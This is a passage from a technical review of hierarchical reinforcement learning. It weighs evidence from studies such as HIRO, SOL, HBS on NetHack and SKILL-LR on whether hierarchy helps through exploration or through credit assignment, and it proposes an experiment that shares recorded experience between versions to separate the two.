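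If exploration is the main cause, a designer could give a flat agent better exploration and avoid the whole problem of rewarding sub-goals.

### Flat agents that explore like a hierarchy

Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, tested the two explanations on four tasks with the simulated ant, one in a maze and three that involved pushing blocks. As in the original tests of HIRO, flat agents made almost no progress on any task, while HIRO did well.

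HIRO normally uses ten-step sub-goals both when it gathers experience and when it trains the manager. One experiment varied the two lengths separately. Training the manager on one-step transitions badly hurt performance on two tasks, but differences among longer lengths had little consistent effect. When gathering experience, longer sub-goals tended to help on three of the four tasks. Even one-step sub-goals allowed some progress, so keeping the same sub-goal for several steps couldn't alone explain HIRO's lead over the flat agents.

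The next experiment gave a flat agent the benefit of the hierarchy's exploration. This "shadow" agent learned from a mixture of its own experience (70%) and HIRO's (30%). It had no manager and no sub-goals, but some versions used multi-step rewards, which pass credit back several steps at once. With three steps, the learning target for a Q-value is

$$r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+3}, a_{t+3}),$$

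where $a_{t+3}$ is the action that the agent's current policy would choose. With this target, the shadow agent roughly matched HIRO on three tasks and did slightly worse in the maze. Multi-step rewards weren't enough by themselves, because a flat agent that had them but explored in the usual way still got nowhere.

Finally, the team replaced HIRO's experience with two simpler ways of exploring:

- *Explore & Exploit* trains one flat agent on the task's reward and another to reach random goals. Every few steps, the program picks which of them controls the robot, choosing the goal-reaching agent 20% of the time.
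- *Switching Ensemble* trains five flat agents on the task's reward and regularly picks one at random to take control.

Explore & Exploit and Switching Ensemble each matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit did worse when the ant had to push a block through a maze, and Switching Ensemble did worse when the ant had to push an obstacle out of the way. Keeping the same agent in control for several steps was almost always better than choosing again at every step.

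Switching Ensemble is stronger evidence against the reward-assignment explanation than Explore & Exploit, because it uses no reward for sub-goals. Explore & Exploit has no manager, but its exploring agent still earns a reward for getting close to a goal, much like HIRO's worker. That reward may help by training the ant to travel, even if it doesn't divide credit for the task.

Nachum and colleagues limit their conclusion to the designs and tasks they tried, and they didn't test whether hierarchy helps an agent transfer skills to new tasks. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008) had also found that exploration was a key benefit of options, though only with options they had designed specially for the task. Most of the other gains came from reusing stored experience, which a flat agent can do equally well.

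### Commitment without separate rewards

In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) found that committing to a skill for several steps was not enough by itself for a hierarchy to beat a flat agent. Their system, SOL, gives each skill its own reward and the manager the task's reward. They compared it with a similar hierarchy whose levels all learned only from the task's reward, and with flat agents that received the task's reward either alone or combined with the skills' rewards.

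One test was a G-shaped maze where the robot has to move away from a nearby goal to get around a wall. The extra rewards were for speed in each of four directions. These are the approximate success rates:

| | Task's reward only | With extra rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Flat agent | 0% | 0% |
| Hierarchy | 0% | 70% |

The flat agent's failure with the extra rewards isn't surprising. If it earns rewards for going both east and west, their sum doesn't favor either direction. A manager can select the reward for going east when the robot needs to go east.

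A small game with zombies shows the same advantage. The agent has to retreat to a temple when its health is low, and it can spend more than 100 steps recovering fully, during which it earns no points. The other agents levelled off at about five kills, while SOL, with one skill for scoring and one for regaining health, kept improving. In another game, the agent has 40 steps to collect gold pieces worth 1 point each and leave by a staircase worth 20. The best plan is to collect eight pieces and then leave, for 28 points. SOL came close to that score, while the others got between 20 and 23.

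The skills' rewards were necessary in these tasks, but they may have worked by improving exploration. Skills that all learn from the same reward can behave alike, and committing to one of several identical skills doesn't lead the agent to new states.

A further experiment by Henaff and colleagues supports this reading. They kept the task's reward for one skill and rewarded the others for visiting states that made them easy to tell apart. In the two small games, this version learned more slowly than SOL but reached a similar final score. This second reward contains no information about the task, so it can't assign credit for it. It must help through the behaviour it produces, either by leading the agent to new experience or by giving the manager more useful skills to choose from.

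### The NetHack study

NetHack is a dungeon game in which a successful run can take tens of thousands of turns, so it seems well suited to a manager that plans far ahead. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) extended SOL for this game. In its method, HBS, the manager sets weights on five rewards for the worker instead of picking one. The five rewards are for revealing new parts of the map, going back up a level, getting better armour, eating, and gaining experience points. The manager's own reward is for revealing the map.

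HBS, SOL and two versions of PPO, one with extra rewards and one without, each had five training runs of 40 billion steps. HBS learned more slowly at first, overtook the others after about five billion steps, and finished with the highest score. It also found a side branch called Sokoban about twice as often as the next-best agent. Entering Sokoban requires going up a staircase, which an agent that always heads downwards will never do.

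To test whether HBS's lead came from the weight its manager gives to distant rewards, the team varied the manager's discount factor in runs of eight billion steps. At 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away is worth almost nothing, while at 0.9995 it keeps about 61% of its value. PPO improved steadily as its discount factor rose to 0.9995 and collapsed above that, so distant rewards matter in this game. But the manager's discount factor had little effect on HBS, which beat PPO's best setting even when that factor was close to 0.99.

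Matthews and colleagues also varied the number of rewards from two to five. HBS generally improved as they added more, whereas SOL got worse. They see HBS as a way of adjusting exploration bonuses during play, which would be hard to do by hand. Even for a flat agent with fixed bonuses, the settings they considered gave 81 combinations, and they could test only some of them.

In their summary, they attribute the gains to exploration, but in the discussion they say only that the gains could come from it. The caution is justified because they did not test a flat agent with the same exploration. The discount test varied only the manager's discount factor and kept the worker's at 0.999. It is evidence against a benefit from very long-range planning, but a manager whose choices last up to 128 steps could still help assign credit over shorter stretches.

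The set-up also favours the exploration explanation in two ways. The shared objective is to reveal the map, so better exploration raises the score directly. The agents could use single commands that cover many turns, such as waiting 99 turns to heal, which reduces the need to assign credit over long time spans.

### Passing credit over several steps at once

de Vries, Moerland and Plaat (2022), in *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tried to isolate the credit explanation. They used grid worlds small enough to store every value in a table, so that neural networks couldn't generalise from one state to another. Only the lowest level took random exploratory actions.

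Their method relabels the manager's sub-goals in stored experience, as hierarchical actor-critic does. Suppose the agent walks through states A, B and C to the goal at D. A one-step flat update credits only the move from C. If sub-goals can span up to three steps, the method can treat D as the sub-goal the manager chose at A, B and C, and update all three choices.

A flat learner can also pass credit back several steps, but only through the intermediate actions. The standard method used in the study stops when it reaches an action that no longer has the highest estimated value. The manager's update skips the intermediate actions.

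In the most informative test, every agent passed rewards back nine steps. The flat agent did this in nine single steps, a two-level system in three jumps of three steps, and a three-level system in one jump of nine. Hierarchical agents were also trained on experience that a flat policy had gathered. Over 200 runs, hierarchical agents found shorter routes to the goal than the flat agent, whichever policy gathered the experience.

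Better exploration probably doesn't explain these gains, because hierarchy often slowed the first search for the goal. On a 20-by-20 grid, a flat agent took 3,064 steps on average to find the goal for the first time, a two-level agent 5,176 and a three-level agent 8,010. The lower levels quickly learned to reach the manager's sub-goals while the manager was still choosing them at random, so they took the agent efficiently to places other than the goal. In a 10-by-10 maze, however, a four-level agent found the goal sooner than a flat one.

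Hierarchy didn't always give a large advantage. Flat agents that passed credit back as far as possible were competitive, especially in the small environments. This fits the shadow agent result, where the agent needed multi-step rewards to match HIRO.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of credit assignment either. The hierarchy's lower levels learn routes to many different states, and the upper levels can combine those routes in new ways. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be possible to separate the effect of combining routes from that of the updates.

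### Rewards that follow the current sub-goal

*Skill-Latent Rewards* introduces SKILL-LR, which changes the rewards directly. A language model writes a list of sub-goals, such as picking up a key, opening a door and reaching the goal, along with rules for judging progress towards each. At every step, a second model identifies the current sub-goal from an image. A third network then predicts the final return from what has happened so far, and the agent's reward is the change in that prediction:

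$$\hat r_{t+1} = F(z_{t+1}) - F(z_t),$$

where $z_t$ describes step $t$ in terms of the current sub-goal and $F$ is the predicted return. If picking up the key raises the prediction from 0.2 to 0.5, the agent earns 0.3 immediately instead of waiting until the end of the task.

On DoorKey, a MiniGrid task with one key and one door, SKILL-LR came close to the best possible score within a few hundred thousand steps, sooner than any other method. In the most useful comparison, a version that judged progress on the whole task instead of the current sub-goal learned more slowly and varied more between runs. PPO with only the task's reward was the slowest, but it eventually caught up and sometimes finished about 5% ahead, so the benefit of SKILL-LR was faster learning rather than a better final policy.

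SKILL-LR had a clearer lead on Unlock-to-Unlock, a BabyAI task with two keys and two doors. However, the version without sub-goals finished training in only one of three runs because its calculations failed in the other two. RUDDER, an earlier method that also redistributes the final reward, failed in all three. PPO trained every time but improved much more slowly than SKILL-LR. These results show that SKILL-LR was more stable, but they provide little evidence of how well the other reward schemes would have worked if their calculations hadn't failed.

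Even on DoorKey, the comparison doesn't rule out exploration as the source of the gains, because changing the reward also changed the agent's experience. An agent rewarded for picking up the key will soon carry it more often and so spend more time learning about the door.

The same uncertainty applies to HiPER's 14-point lead over PPO with the same prompt, because each method gathered its own experience. Peng and colleagues prove that, if the value functions are exact, HiPER's learning signal for actions is no noisier than a flat learner's, which gives a reason to expect a benefit from reward assignment alone.

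### Exchanging the experience

To separate the two causes, an experiment would have to hold the hierarchy and exploration fixed and vary only the reward assignment. Every version would have the same manager, worker, sub-goals and time limits. A separate policy would gather all the experience, and each version would apply its own reward scheme to that same data. Any difference in the final policies would then come from the reward assignment.

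Suppose a system succeeds on 90% of tasks when its worker earns a reward for obedience and on 50% when the worker receives only the task's reward. A second test could train a new worker on only the task's reward, using the experience recorded from the worker rewarded for obedience. If the new worker reached 90%, the obedience reward would have helped by producing better experience. If it reached only 50%, the obedience reward would have helped by changing how the worker learned from that experience. A result in between would suggest that both mattered.

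The main practical difficulty is that a learner trained only on another system's records can badly overestimate the value of actions that rarely appear in them. The shadow agent avoided this by gathering 70% of its experience itself, but that means differences in exploration can again affect the results. Researchers could repeat the test with several proportions of shared experience and check whether the gap between the reward schemes shrinks as the proportion rises.

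The foraging experiment by Marzi and colleagues changed only the workers' rewards, but each version gathered its own experience, so HiMPo's lead could still have come from better exploration.
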